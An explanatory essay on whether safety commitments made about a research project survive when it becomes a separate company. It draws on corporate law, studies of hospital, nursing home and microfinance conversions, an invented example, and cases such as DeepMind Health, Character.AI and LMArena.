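# Whether safety commitments survive when a research project becomes its own company

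## What separation does to a promise

Many companies begin as research projects inside another organization, such as a technology firm's laboratory, a university department or a nonprofit. A company formed from another organization's project, team or unit is a *spin-out*, and that organization is its *parent*. In a *conversion*, by contrast, the organization itself changes from a nonprofit, or a business controlled by one, into a company that investors can own and profit from.

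Before a research project separates from its parent organization, the parent may make promises about the work. An AI laboratory publishes a policy on the dangers it will test for before releasing a model. A university tells a funder that a committee will review any experiment on dangerous viruses. A charity's founding document commits its research to the public's benefit. These are all *safety commitments*, stated undertakings to limit harm from the work. They can be policies, contract terms, clauses in a founding document or legal duties. After the separation, someone else does the work, or the same people do it for different owners, and it is not obvious which promises still bind anyone.

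By default, a newly founded company starts with almost none of the safety commitments that applied to the research project. How many carry over depends on how the project left and what kind of promise each one was.

### Five ways out

- Staff leave and found a company. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several colleagues left in 2026 to start Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Anthropic began this way too, with people from OpenAI.
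- A parent carves out a unit. Alphabet, Google's owner, did this with the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, which by October 2026 was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion (Deutscher (2026), in *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*, relays the figures from Bloomberg).
- A university licenses an invention to a start-up. Stanford owned the patent on PageRank, the method for ranking web pages that Larry Page worked out there as a student, and licensed it to Google.
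- A nonprofit converts. OpenAI's business is now OpenAI Group PBC, with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation alongside it, as the Future of Life Institute (2026) records.
- An owner sells a unit, or a whole company. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, went to Unilever in 2000 and later accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting the brand's political activism, a quarrel that Fortune (2026) revisits as a warning for AI companies.

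The effect of a separation on a promise depends on who owes the promise afterward. When staff leave to start a company, the parent still owes whatever it promised, though it may no longer be doing the work the promise covers. The founders may owe their old employer confidentiality, but that protects the employer's secrets, not the public. A parent that carves out a unit controls both parties for a while and can set more or less the terms it likes. A university that spins out a company can set terms in the licence but has little other control. In a conversion, the organization that made the promise may still exist in a changed form. In a sale, the company keeps its contracts under a new owner if the buyer takes its shares, but a buyer that takes the assets may leave the company behind with its obligations.

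### Why the slate starts clean

A company is a legal person, separate from its founders, its shareholders and other companies in the same group. *Theories of Corporate Groups* (Harper Ho, 2012) explains that US corporate law does not recognize a corporate group as a legal entity, and that each member is governed separately by the law of the place where it is incorporated. So even a wholly owned subsidiary does not owe what its parent promised. Similarly, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals, drawing on a South Dakota ruling, treats a contractual obligation as ordinarily owed only to the other parties to the contract.

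A new company is then bound only by what it signs, what its charter contains and what the law requires. (The *charter* is the certificate of incorporation, the founding legal document of a US company, which fixes its purpose and its classes of shares.) Discovery Loop is a *public benefit corporation*, or PBC, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. That duty comes from the company's own charter and the statute behind it, not from Google. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) lists Alphabet among the investors in a $1.2 billion round, but an investment does not bind a company to the investor's safety policies unless the deal includes them.

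Asset purchases work much the same way. Under the general rule in US courts, a company that buys another's assets does not take on its liabilities unless it expressly or implicitly agreed to, the deal was in effect a merger, the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or the parties used the deal to escape the liabilities by fraud.

The exceptions are narrow in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies. In *Magnolia's at Bethany, LLC v. Artesian Consulting Engineers, Inc* (2011), a Delaware Superior Court case, a developer's condominium had a leaking roof that would cost about $2 million to repair. Meridian, the firm that designed the building, had since sold some of its assets to a company named Artesian for $130,000. Artesian got Meridian's computers, vehicles, unfinished contracts and the use of its name. It also took on Meridian's employees, rented its premises, signed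 its owner to a ten-year consulting agreement, and later advertised the condominium on Facebook among its projects. The developer sued Artesian, but the judge dismissed the case. The judge found that the advertisement was not an agreement to take on a debt, and that the deal was not a disguised merger because Artesian had bought only some of the assets and had paid in cash rather than stock. Artesian also did not count as a continuation of Meridian, because the test in Delaware is whether the corporate entity continues, with the same officers, directors or stockholders, not whether the business does.

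An entire research team could therefore move to a new company, with its name, desks and unfinished experiments, and that company might still inherit no duty. A carve-out in which the parent holds most of the shares comes closer to the continuation exception, since the old and new companies share an owner. But under the Delaware test, courts also look for only one corporation remaining after the transfer, and a parent normally continues to exist.

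Other states have different rules. California adds an exception for a buyer that keeps making the seller's products with no outward sign of a new owner, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Chart Presents State-by-State Policy With Case Citations* (2016). Texas has abolished the merger and continuation exceptions by statute, while most states keep all four, and Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* notes that the exceptions can apply to ordinary contract debts as well as claims over defective products. Some federal statutes can also make a successor liable, including those on employee benefits, family and medical leave, and contaminated land, according to the law firm CMM LLP.

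By contrast, a company's obligations do carry over when it merges or merely changes its legal form. The Delaware Code's *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025) provides that "all debts, liabilities and duties" of the merging companies attach to the company that remains. In *Fitzsimmons v. Western Airlines*, as summarized by the case-summary site Lexplug, the court held that a collective bargaining agreement would survive a merger and bind the surviving company. Like most safety commitments, that agreement was a promise about future conduct.

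Under section 266 of the Delaware Code, a company can change its legal form and still count as the same entity, with the same duties. A charitable corporation cannot use the section if doing so would cause it to lose or impair its charitable status, and a parallel provision limits mergers into stock companies, so a Delaware charity cannot become a business just by filing a certificate.

These statutes concern duties, however, and a policy that its author could withdraw at will was never a duty in their sense. A successor that inherits everything inherits both the policy and the freedom to drop it.

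### Five questions and one promise

To judge whether a commitment is likely to survive, it helps to put the same five questions to it each time:

1. Who can change it?
2. Who can enforce it? A claimant needs *standing*, the legal right to bring that particular claim to court.
3. Who would learn of a breach?
4. What is the remedy?
5. Does it bind the next owner?

When Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its mission, he had little public information about the company's inner workings and had to guess at the rest, according to ProMarket (2024). The article proposes that AI laboratories should disclose as much as public companies do, including their charters and major contracts. It concedes that public scrutiny is an imperfect substitute for legal enforcement, but enforcement is also difficult without information.

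Now take a single promise, *no release without outside testing*, and write it down in four different forms.

| Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who would learn of a breach | Remedy | Next owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Management or the board, alone | As a rule, nobody outside | Staff, and outsiders if someone talks | Criticism, resignations | Free to drop it |
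| Contract | The parties, together | The other party | The other party, if it has audit or notice rights | Damages, termination, sometimes a court order | Bound after a merger or share purchase; after an asset purchase, usually only by agreement |
| Charter clause | The board and a majority of shares, or a higher vote if the charter sets one | Shareholders, within limits | Directors; the clause is public but compliance is not | A court order, or a claim against directors | Bound after a share purchase, until it has the votes to amend; not bound after an asset purchase |
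| Statute | The legislature | The officials or claimants the statute names | A regulator, if companies must report to it | Fines, orders | Bound if it does what the statute covers |

An *internal policy* is a rule that an organization sets for itself and can change without anyone else's consent. AI developers have made many of their best-known promises in this form. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the *safety frameworks* of a dozen companies. These are published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They commonly include conditions for halting deployment. Even if those conditions are detailed and sincere, the company that wrote them can change them at any time.

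Putting a safety promise in a contract lets a second party enforce it, but this helps only if that party wants the promise kept. Suppose the parent licenses its model to the spin-out on condition of outside testing, and also owns a third of the spin-out's shares. The parent then profits from the same release it is supposed to block until the testing is done, and the two companies can agree to drop the condition at any time. People the model might harm are not parties to the contract and generally cannot sue to enforce it.

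The charter clause can be amended, though it looks the most permanent. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching texts, says a charter is not a "forever" contract. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, any part of the charter can be changed, including the company's purpose, but only if the board proposes the amendment and the holders of a majority of the outstanding shares approve it. Founders can make changes harder by requiring a larger vote. If the charter requires a two-thirds vote for some action, removing that requirement also takes a two-thirds vote.

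Even a clause of that kind applies only to the actions its wording covers. In one case before the Delaware Court of Chancery, a company's charter required two-thirds of the voting power to approve charter amendments. The board wanted to convert the company into a Nevada corporation, which Delaware's statute allows by simple majority, and the chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes. The court held that a simple majority was enough for the conversion. A testing clause protected by a high vote requirement should therefore apply that requirement to mergers and changes of legal form as well as amendments.

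Only the statute binds a buyer of assets that has its own charter and never signed anything. The legislature decides what the statute covers, and a testing law that applies only to companies above a certain size may well not cover a spin-out in its first years.

### What can be lost with the wording intact

Even if the lawyers transfer a promise to the new company word for word, the authority to act on it, the staff and money behind it, and the conduct it calls for may not carry over.

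The wording of a promise survives separation best, because it is easy to copy. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared the stated missions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found almost the same language about benefiting humanity in all of them, although the companies' legal structures differ considerably. Lévesque concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. Three companies with the same enormous need for capital are weak evidence about legal structures in general. But if the conclusion is even roughly right, a reader can predict very little from a company's mission statement.

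A board with the legal right to stop a release may still not use it if it expects the engineers to quit and the next funding round to collapse. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies have concentrated on weakening shareholders, when the bigger threat to a private company's mission may be the other groups around it in the American technology world.

The Tarn Institute, an invented nonprofit, builds models that design proteins. Its one-sentence policy is that Tarn releases no model without outside testing. The safety director can stop a release and has six people and $2 million a year to back that decision. A university laboratory gets each finished model for eight weeks and tries to make it design toxins. The laboratory has found a problem twice, and Tarn held the model back both times.

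Tarn then spins out a company, Tarn Bio. The founders sincerely intend to keep the promise, and they copy the sentence into the new charter. The safety director stays at the institute, and the replacement reports to the head of product and can only give advice. Two of the six staff move to the company, one of them part-time, and the testing budget is whatever money remains at the end of the quarter. Then a rival announces a launch date. Tarn Bio gives a consultancy three days with an earlier version of its model, receives a four-page memo recommending further work, and releases the finished model the following Monday.

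It is unclear whether Tarn Bio has broken its promise, because someone outside the company did test a model before the release. A shareholder who wanted to sue would first have to find out that the test lasted three days, then persuade a judge that "outside testing" meant eight weeks with the finished version, although the promise specifies neither. The institute's policy and the company's charter use the same words. To carry over the rest of the institute's practice, the founders would have had to write down which version testers get, how long they have it, who picks them, and who can refuse a release, with that person's budget outside the head of product's control.

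## What studies of conversions and spin-offs have measured

Too few AI laboratories have converted or have spun out companies for anyone to calculate how often their safety commitments survive. Hospitals, nursing homes and small lenders have changed owners often enough for researchers to study the effects. The researchers tracked deaths, staffing, loan sizes and promotions rather than safety commitments as such. These measures show whether an organization still behaved as it had before.

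The usual worry is *mission drift*, which *Microfinance and Mission Drift* (Biradar and Deas, 2025) defines as an organization's gradual departure from its founding social objectives. An organization that changed owners might have drifted anyway, so most of the studies compare such organizations with similar ones that kept the same owners.

### Hospitals

In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of 237 US hospitals that had become for-profit between 2003 and 2010. They compared these with 631 hospitals that had not converted, in the two years before and the two years after each conversion, according to *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn't mean lower quality, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. They matched each converting hospital with up to three nonprofit hospitals of similar size, location and teaching status.

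The finances of hospitals that converted to for-profit status improved. Their death rates, quality scores and share of poor or minority patients did not get worse relative to hospitals that did not convert. In *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (Harvard Gazette, 2014), Jha argues that for-profit or nonprofit status is "a distraction" for anyone who wants better hospital care.

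That may go too far. The Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016) points out that the hospitals that converted were struggling, and a hospital of similar size and location is not necessarily as short of money. The new owners' cash could have offset any harm from their incentives. Two years is also a short time, and conditions that states can attach to a conversion may have kept some of these hospitals from changing their conduct. The result may not hold for other decades either. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* notes that data from the 1990s generally linked conversion to higher mortality as well as higher margins.

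Some newer studies compare existing for-profit and nonprofit hospitals but don't follow any through a conversion. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals called their staffing unsafe, against 54% at nonprofits. In *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction*, heart attack patients had a slightly lower death rate at for-profit hospitals, 6.26% against 6.53%, but more of the survivors were back in hospital within 30 days. The two kinds of hospital differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of ownership. Together, they suggest that hospitals can have thinner staffing without a visible rise in deaths.

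### Nursing homes

The results for nursing homes are worse. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines US homes bought by private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit. Because about 70% of US nursing homes are for-profit, the researchers could compare these homes with others that also had profit-seeking owners. They had national data from 2000 to 2017 and could also separate the effect of the new owner from the effect of joining a chain (Tradeoffs, *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality*, 2021).

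Private equity ownership raised mortality among nursing home patients by 11%, for example from 100 deaths per 1,000 patients to about 111. Private equity homes took in healthier patients, which would have hidden some of this effect in a plain comparison of death rates. The researchers corrected for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences which home a patient enters but should not otherwise affect survival. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, estimated a 10% increase, or 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell.

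The 11% applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on the instrument, and Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling on a subset of patients. Most of these homes were never charities, so the study is evidence about how hard an owner pushes for profit, and only indirectly about conversion.

*Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reviews research on nursing home conversions. Homes in the US and Sweden that became for-profit later declined on some quality measures. But homes that became nonprofit generally improved both before and after the change. Conversion cannot have caused the earlier improvement, so some of the apparent effect probably comes from which homes choose to convert.

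### Microfinance

Microfinance institutions make small loans to poor people. Many began as charities and later became companies, often regulated banks, to get access to deposits and commercial funding. Their mission is defined largely by whom they serve, so if they drift from it, their mix of borrowers should change.

One group of researchers followed 66 lenders through the change. Interest rates fell by 3.9 percentage points, and the average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Poorer people tend to borrow less, so larger loans may mean that a lender has moved to richer customers. Mersland, one of the researchers, also suggests that a better-funded lender may now be able to lend the same customers the amounts they need.

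Women's World Banking, a nonprofit network that supports lending to women, compared 27 lenders in the five years after they became companies with 25 that had not converted. MicroCapital reports that the share of women among the converted lenders' clients fell from 88% to 60%, and that these lenders made loans two to three times as large as the others did. Women's World Banking had begun the study out of concern about mission drift, but it did not blame the profit motive. It suggested that general economic growth might explain the larger loans, according to Kiviat in *Time*.

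Growth is a less obvious explanation for the fall in the share of women, but a falling share does not mean fewer women got loans. A lender with 10,000 clients, 88% of them women, serves 8,800 women. If it doubles in size and the share drops to 60%, it serves 12,000 women. Whether that counts as drift depends on whether the mission was to serve mainly women or to serve as many women as possible, and a founding document may well not specify which.

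Sherpa (2025) matched lenders in Nepal that had become profit-oriented with similar ones that had not, and found that profitability fell at first and rose later. The number of clients and the size of loans were both increasing. Sherpa reads this as mission drift, but this study also relies on loan size, which is only a rough guide to how poor a borrower is.

An organization's conduct can also change while the wording of its commitments stays the same, as in the Tarn Bio example. Maîtrot (2018) observed microfinance staff at work and found hard selling, forced loan renewals and abusive debt collection. Senior managers had not planned these practices, which resulted from decisions moving down to the branches. Maîtrot calls this "practice drift" to distinguish it from mission drift.

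### What founders take with them

When staff leave to start a company, the new firm has no earlier record to compare it with, but researchers can still ask whether it resembles the parent.

Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, used fifty years of legal directories to trace 134 Silicon Valley law firms whose founders came from other local firms. A new firm was more likely to promote a woman to partner if its parent had a long history of women partners, and less likely if women had long worked at the parent only as associates (junior lawyers). On average, the 134 firms were as likely to promote women as firms without a local parent, because the two effects canceled out.

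In the main analysis, the parent firm's history made a significant difference, but the years a founder had spent working alongside women partners did not. That fits Phillips's theory that founders copy routines, such as how a firm schedules work or assigns cases, often without thinking about how those routines affect women. But Phillips did not observe any routine being copied. Only 18 of the 134 firms promoted a woman during the study, and the models had around 30 variables, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

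The parent firm's history mattered more when the founder was a former associate than when they were a former partner. Associates have usually seen only one way to run a firm, while partners often leave because they want to run one differently. At the invented Tarn Institute, for example, a junior scientist who had always seen models go to the university laboratory might set up the same arrangement at a new company without much thought, but a former director who resented the eight-week wait might choose not to keep it.

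Founders also copy practices that do not work. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002), which covers 513 law firms, found that new firms were more likely to fail if their founders had recently left a failed parent. Phillips expects inheritance to be strongest where routines are easy to transfer, as in a law firm. Founders can bring along a habit of reviewing each other's work more easily than a testing team and its computers.

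Inherited habits then have to last as the company grows. Researchers at the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies interviewed founders and chief executives of young Silicon Valley technology firms about how they hired, kept and supervised staff, and identified five common models. Founders using the "commitment" model, for example, hired people who fitted the culture and relied on their sense of belonging, while those using the "bureaucracy" model relied on formal procedures.

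*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) includes 86 companies whose founders had started with one of the five models. At 46 of them, the current chief executive described the same model. The typical company in the project was about six years old at the first visit, so only around half of the founders' models lasted that long.

Changing the model roughly tripled a company's risk of failure, whereas hiring an outsider as chief executive had no clear effect. Among 42 companies that later went public, those that had changed models without bringing in an outside chief executive grew in market value about 5% more slowly each month. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001), in *Labor Pains*, had already found in a sample of more than 100 firms that such changes increased staff turnover, especially among the most senior employees, who are often the people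 who know why a practice exists.

Companies may also have made the changes because they were already in trouble. Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that companies often change how they manage staff to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors in a financial crunch. The researchers controlled for revenue and counted only later failures, but they had just 28 failures to study and relied on founders' memories of how the companies had started. The findings on employment models also may not apply to safety commitments. Dropping outside testing would provoke the same departures only if staff saw the testing as part of what they had agreed to when they joined.

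### Why the results differ, and what carries over to AI

Hospitals probably came out better than nursing homes partly because outsiders can check on a hospital more easily. But ease of checking depends on who produces the data. *Change of Ownership and Quality of Home Health Agency Care* covers 429 US agencies that changed owners from 2016 to 2019, including 60 that went from nonprofit or government ownership to for-profit. Three years later, their quality ratings had risen by almost half a star. The agencies themselves reported the measures that improved, such as how well patients could bathe. Hospital admissions, which appear in insurance claims, did not change. One explanation the researchers give is that agencies can inflate the measures they report.

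AI developers run many of the safety tests whose results they publish, so their figures are more like the star ratings than the hospital admissions. The worst outcomes are also too rare for a study to detect a change in their rate. Suppose ten AI companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic accident every year, and conversion doubles that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Either way, there would most likely be no accidents, and a study like Joynt's would show no difference.

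Buyers can sometimes do the checking. A hospital patient usually has a doctor who knows something about the hospital, while a nursing home resident may be too ill to compare homes or to leave. Constantine Yannelis, who co-wrote the private equity study, told Quartz that homes have little incentive to provide better care (*Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*). Microfinance borrowers can judge an interest rate, and rates did fall. But mission drift hurts people who no longer get loans, and they are not customers. AI is similar to microfinance here. A business can tell whether a model writes good software, but it has much less reason to find out whether the model would help a stranger make a toxin.

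A regulator can set minimum standards where buyers have no reason to maintain them. But nursing homes had care standards, and compliance fell under private equity ownership. Such standards therefore work only if inspectors notice violations and the penalty exceeds the savings from violating them. In AI, the standard is often just an internal policy, the developer's own safety framework.

None of these percentages can be applied to AI projects. The hospitals that converted were in financial trouble, while an AI project often leaves its parent because investors want to put money into it. A hospital also does much the same work after a conversion as before, but an AI company's next model may be more dangerous than its last, so a company that keeps every test it inherited can still end up with less protection. To judge whether it has, someone needs to know what the tests were and which dangers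 they could detect. Joynt and her colleagues could use Medicare's records from the two years before each conversion, but an AI project's parent would have to write down the details of the tests before the project leaves.

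## Listing the parent's safeguards before the project leaves

The parent should list the project's safeguards before anyone agrees to the terms of the separation. Until then, it can withhold staff, money or inventions if the founders reject a condition, and it still employs the people who know how each test works.

Policy documents are a poor starting point, because some safeguards are habits that nobody wrote down. An engineer on the parent's payroll may read the project's access logs every Monday, for example, without any rule requiring it. It works better to take a recent piece of work, such as the last model the project released, and follow it from the first idea to the release. Whoever makes the list notes every point at which someone could have stopped, delayed or changed the work. Five kinds of safeguard are worth asking about by name:

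- Review boards: what they see, who appoints the members, and whether they can refuse or only advise.
- Release rules: which version testers get, for how long, and who can say no.
- Data limits: what the project may use, for what purpose, and who gave permission.
- Security staff: who guards the models and laboratories, and who pays them.
- Publication rules: who reads a paper for hazards before it goes out, and what they can remove.

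The five questions used earlier, from who can change a safeguard to whether it binds the next owner, then apply to each safeguard. The list should mark every safeguard that exists only as the parent's internal policy, because the new company starts without it.

The parent and the founders then decide whether the new company will adopt each safeguard on the list, replace it, or let it lapse. If they let one lapse, a named person should sign for that decision so that nobody can later call it an oversight.

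Here is how the list might look for the Tarn Institute, the invented nonprofit whose founders copied one sentence about outside testing into the charter of their new company, Tarn Bio.

| Safeguard | Form | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Who would learn of a breach | Remedy | Does it bind Tarn Bio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory tests each finished model for eight weeks | Internal policy only | Tarn's board | Nobody outside | The laboratory and Tarn's staff | Criticism | No |
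| The safety director can stop a release | Internal policy only | Tarn's board | Nobody outside | Tarn's staff | Criticism, resignations | No |
| The safety director has six staff and $2 million a year | Internal policy only | Tarn's board, in each budget | Nobody outside | Tarn's staff | Criticism, resignations | No |
| Models stay on the institute's guarded servers | Internal policy only | Tarn's management | Nobody outside | Tarn's security staff | Staff discipline | No |
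| Two scientists check every paper for hazards | Internal policy only | Tarn's management | Nobody outside | Readers, perhaps too late | Withdrawal of the paper | No |
| A committee reviews risky laboratory experiments | Contract with a funder | Tarn and the funder | The funder | The funder, from yearly reports | Loss of the grant | Only if it takes over the grant |
| Patient data serve vaccine research only | Contract with a hospital | Tarn and the hospital | The hospital | The hospital, if it audits | Damages, loss of the data | Only if it signs with the hospital |
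| Laboratories register before holding certain toxins | Federal law | Congress and the regulator | The federal government | Inspectors | Fines, loss of registration | Yes, if it holds them |

Five of the eight safeguards exist only as Tarn's internal policy. The founders had copied the first and forgotten the next two. With the list in front of them, they could instead offer the university laboratory an enforceable contract that gives it eight weeks with every finished model.

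The hospital has more leverage than any other party in the table. Tarn Bio cannot use the patient data without the hospital's agreement, so the hospital can set conditions before the company starts work.

### Google's chatbot rules and Character.AI

When staff simply resign, the parent may have no chance to negotiate over such a list. At Google, the engineer Daniel De Freitas started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and some employees worried about its risks, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business. De Freitas and a fellow researcher, Noam Shazeer, wanted to release the chatbot, by then renamed LaMDA. Business Insider, also drawing on the Journal, reports that executives refused to let them send it to outside researchers, add it to Google Assistant or demonstrate it to the public, saying it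 did not meet Google's standards for AI safety and fairness.

Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI work, mentioned bias, toxicity and safety as reasons for caution, but Google also had its commercial reputation to protect, as Gizmodo reports. People who saw a Google chatbot produce hateful misinformation might trust its search results less, a risk that a start-up with no search engine would not face.

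De Freitas and Shazeer left near the end of 2021, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had asked them to stay. They founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbot. Google had enforced its internal standards by refusing to release the product, but it could not stop the two engineers' new company from releasing one.

In August 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology, and both founders went back to work for Google. That October Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, Google and the two founders in a federal court in Florida. Her suit and others alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to mental health crises and suicides among young people.

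All of them agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The cases came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026) quotes the Florida filing as describing a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims." The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)). The settlement therefore produced no finding that a chatbot caused a death or that Google was responsible for what its former employees built.

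It is also unclear whether Google's standards would have prevented the alleged harms. Dean described objections about bias, toxicity and false information, while the lawsuits were about teenagers' mental health. Google also later released a public chatbot, Bard, which ran on LaMDA. Still, De Freitas and Shazeer had heard Google's objections in person, and a written list of them would have given the new company a start on its own risk assessment. Google had little leverage over the two men in 2021, but by 2024 it was negotiating a licence and could ask for conditions.

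Leaving can also make the rules stricter, which was the aim of Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI.

### DeepMind's promises under Google

When Google acquired DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, DeepMind tried to protect its work by getting Google's agreement to set up an ethics board that would oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. But a seller is badly placed to enforce such a promise once the buyer owns it; DeepMind's founders now worked for Google.

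They later tried to get a more independent legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) relays a Wall Street Journal report that they proposed options including a partial spin-out and a structure like those nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's owner, ended the talks in April 2021.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave staff the news on a video call and said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Fudzilla (2021) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, sat on the board after moving to Google, and that DeepMind's chief operating officer was about to join. Seven years after the sale, DeepMind's work did get an ethics review, but mostly by executives of the company that would profit from it.

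DeepMind made separate promises about medical records. Its health unit, launched in 2016, built Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), had provided data on 1.6 million patients without their consent. DeepMind promised that the data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services." It also published its NHS contracts and appointed a panel of outside reviewers. The last annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) covered subjects including data governance and security, and linked to the Streams agreements with four NHS trusts.

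In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. This was the reverse of a spin-out, but it raised the same question of whether each safeguard would survive, and that depended on the safeguard's form.

The panel, which DeepMind had created itself, did not survive. DeepMind said it focused too much on the UK for a business that would operate internationally, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Google announced no plans to appoint a similar panel or to keep publishing its NHS contracts (Medical Device Network).

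Even before that, the panel had been a weak safeguard because it could only advise. Its members had reportedly questioned how much information they got, how much force their recommendations had, and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google (Engadget, *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*). In its last report, the panel publicly warned that DeepMind might "exert excessive monopoly power" over the hospitals that used Streams, a risk that TechCrunch links to the way DeepMind bundled the app with its own data systems.

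The hospital contracts lasted better. Google could not simply take them over, and Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google* attributes delays in the move partly to renegotiating them. Yeovil District Hospital dropped out at that point, saying it did not need Streams. The other hospitals with contracts moved to Google, according to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*. The UK's data protection regulator, which had audited the Royal Free's use of the app, said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place.

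The pledge about Google accounts is harder to judge. Privacy experts said that the transfer threatened it. According to DOTmed, DeepMind replied that hospitals still controlled their data, that the contracts had not yet moved to Google, and that the data was still stored where it always had been. That is consistent with keeping the records apart from people's Google accounts, but the promise also covered Google "services," and Streams was about to become one. Whoever wrote the pledge seems not to have considered that Google might one day run the app itself. Making a list beforehand would have brought up the problem, since the last question on it is whether the promise binds the next owner.

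### Assumptions and missions at small research groups

A small research group may have few written safeguards to list. Its donors may instead be relying on what they believe the staff want.

The research group Epoch, now called Epoch AI, said at its founding in 2022 that it would support AI strategy and improve forecasts of when AI might transform society. In April 2025 its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, launched Mechanize, a company that makes simulated workplaces and other training material for AI and aims to automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Besiroglu was leaving Epoch to lead Mechanize.

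Critics objected that people whose research AI safety donors had helped fund were now trying to speed up AI. Some also asked whether Mechanize would use tests that Epoch had developed and, if so, pay for them. Barnett presented the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from broad automation. The founders had argued publicly for some time that others overstated the risks of AI, so they could reasonably say that they had not changed sides. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said that views within the organization varied and that he had grown more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more.

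In its founding statement, Epoch promised research and forecasts but did not promise to slow AI down. The critics were upset about losing something Epoch had never put in writing. Before a group like this splits, it could ask its main donors what they think they were funding and add their answers to the list. Some answers would turn out to be misunderstandings, which are better discovered before the new company launches. The question about Epoch's tests is simpler, since a written agreement on who owns them and who may use them would settle it.

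Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people reason, took far more care over its spin-out. Its staff had built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. In 2023 Ought sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and most of the staff moved there. According to Ought (2023), three directors with no stake in the new company made the decision to sell, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Ought kept some of Elicit's shares.

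This procedure protects the charity from selling its work too cheaply to its own staff, but it does less to protect any particular safeguard. Ought announced that Elicit would share its mission, which it described as ensuring that progress in machine learning can help people "arrive at good answers to challenging questions." Elicit described the shared mission as scaling up good reasoning with machine learning, "starting with researchers." The two versions are close, but a company could satisfy the second by selling a good search tool to scientists.

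Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, though it might resume its work if Elicit returned profits to its investors. So Ought, the shareholder with the best reason to watch over the mission, had few people left to do it, and its own future depended on Elicit's financial success.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

Chatbot Arena published promises about fairness and openness rather than safety, and several versions of its rules are still available to compare. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The votes determine the models' ranking, which AI companies cite when they launch products.

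LMSYS (2024), the group behind the project, set out its rules while it was still at the university. The whole platform was open source, so anyone could inspect it or run a copy. The group would periodically publish 20% of its voting data, including the questions and answers. When asked about conflicts of interest, it said its only funding was gifts with "no strings attached".

In April 2025 the project became a company, LMArena. The founders had not settled on a business model, but LMArena promised to remain neutral and open and said its ranking would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider." A month later it announced $100 million in funding and listed what it would "always provide," including an open platform and transparent, science-driven rules (LMArena).

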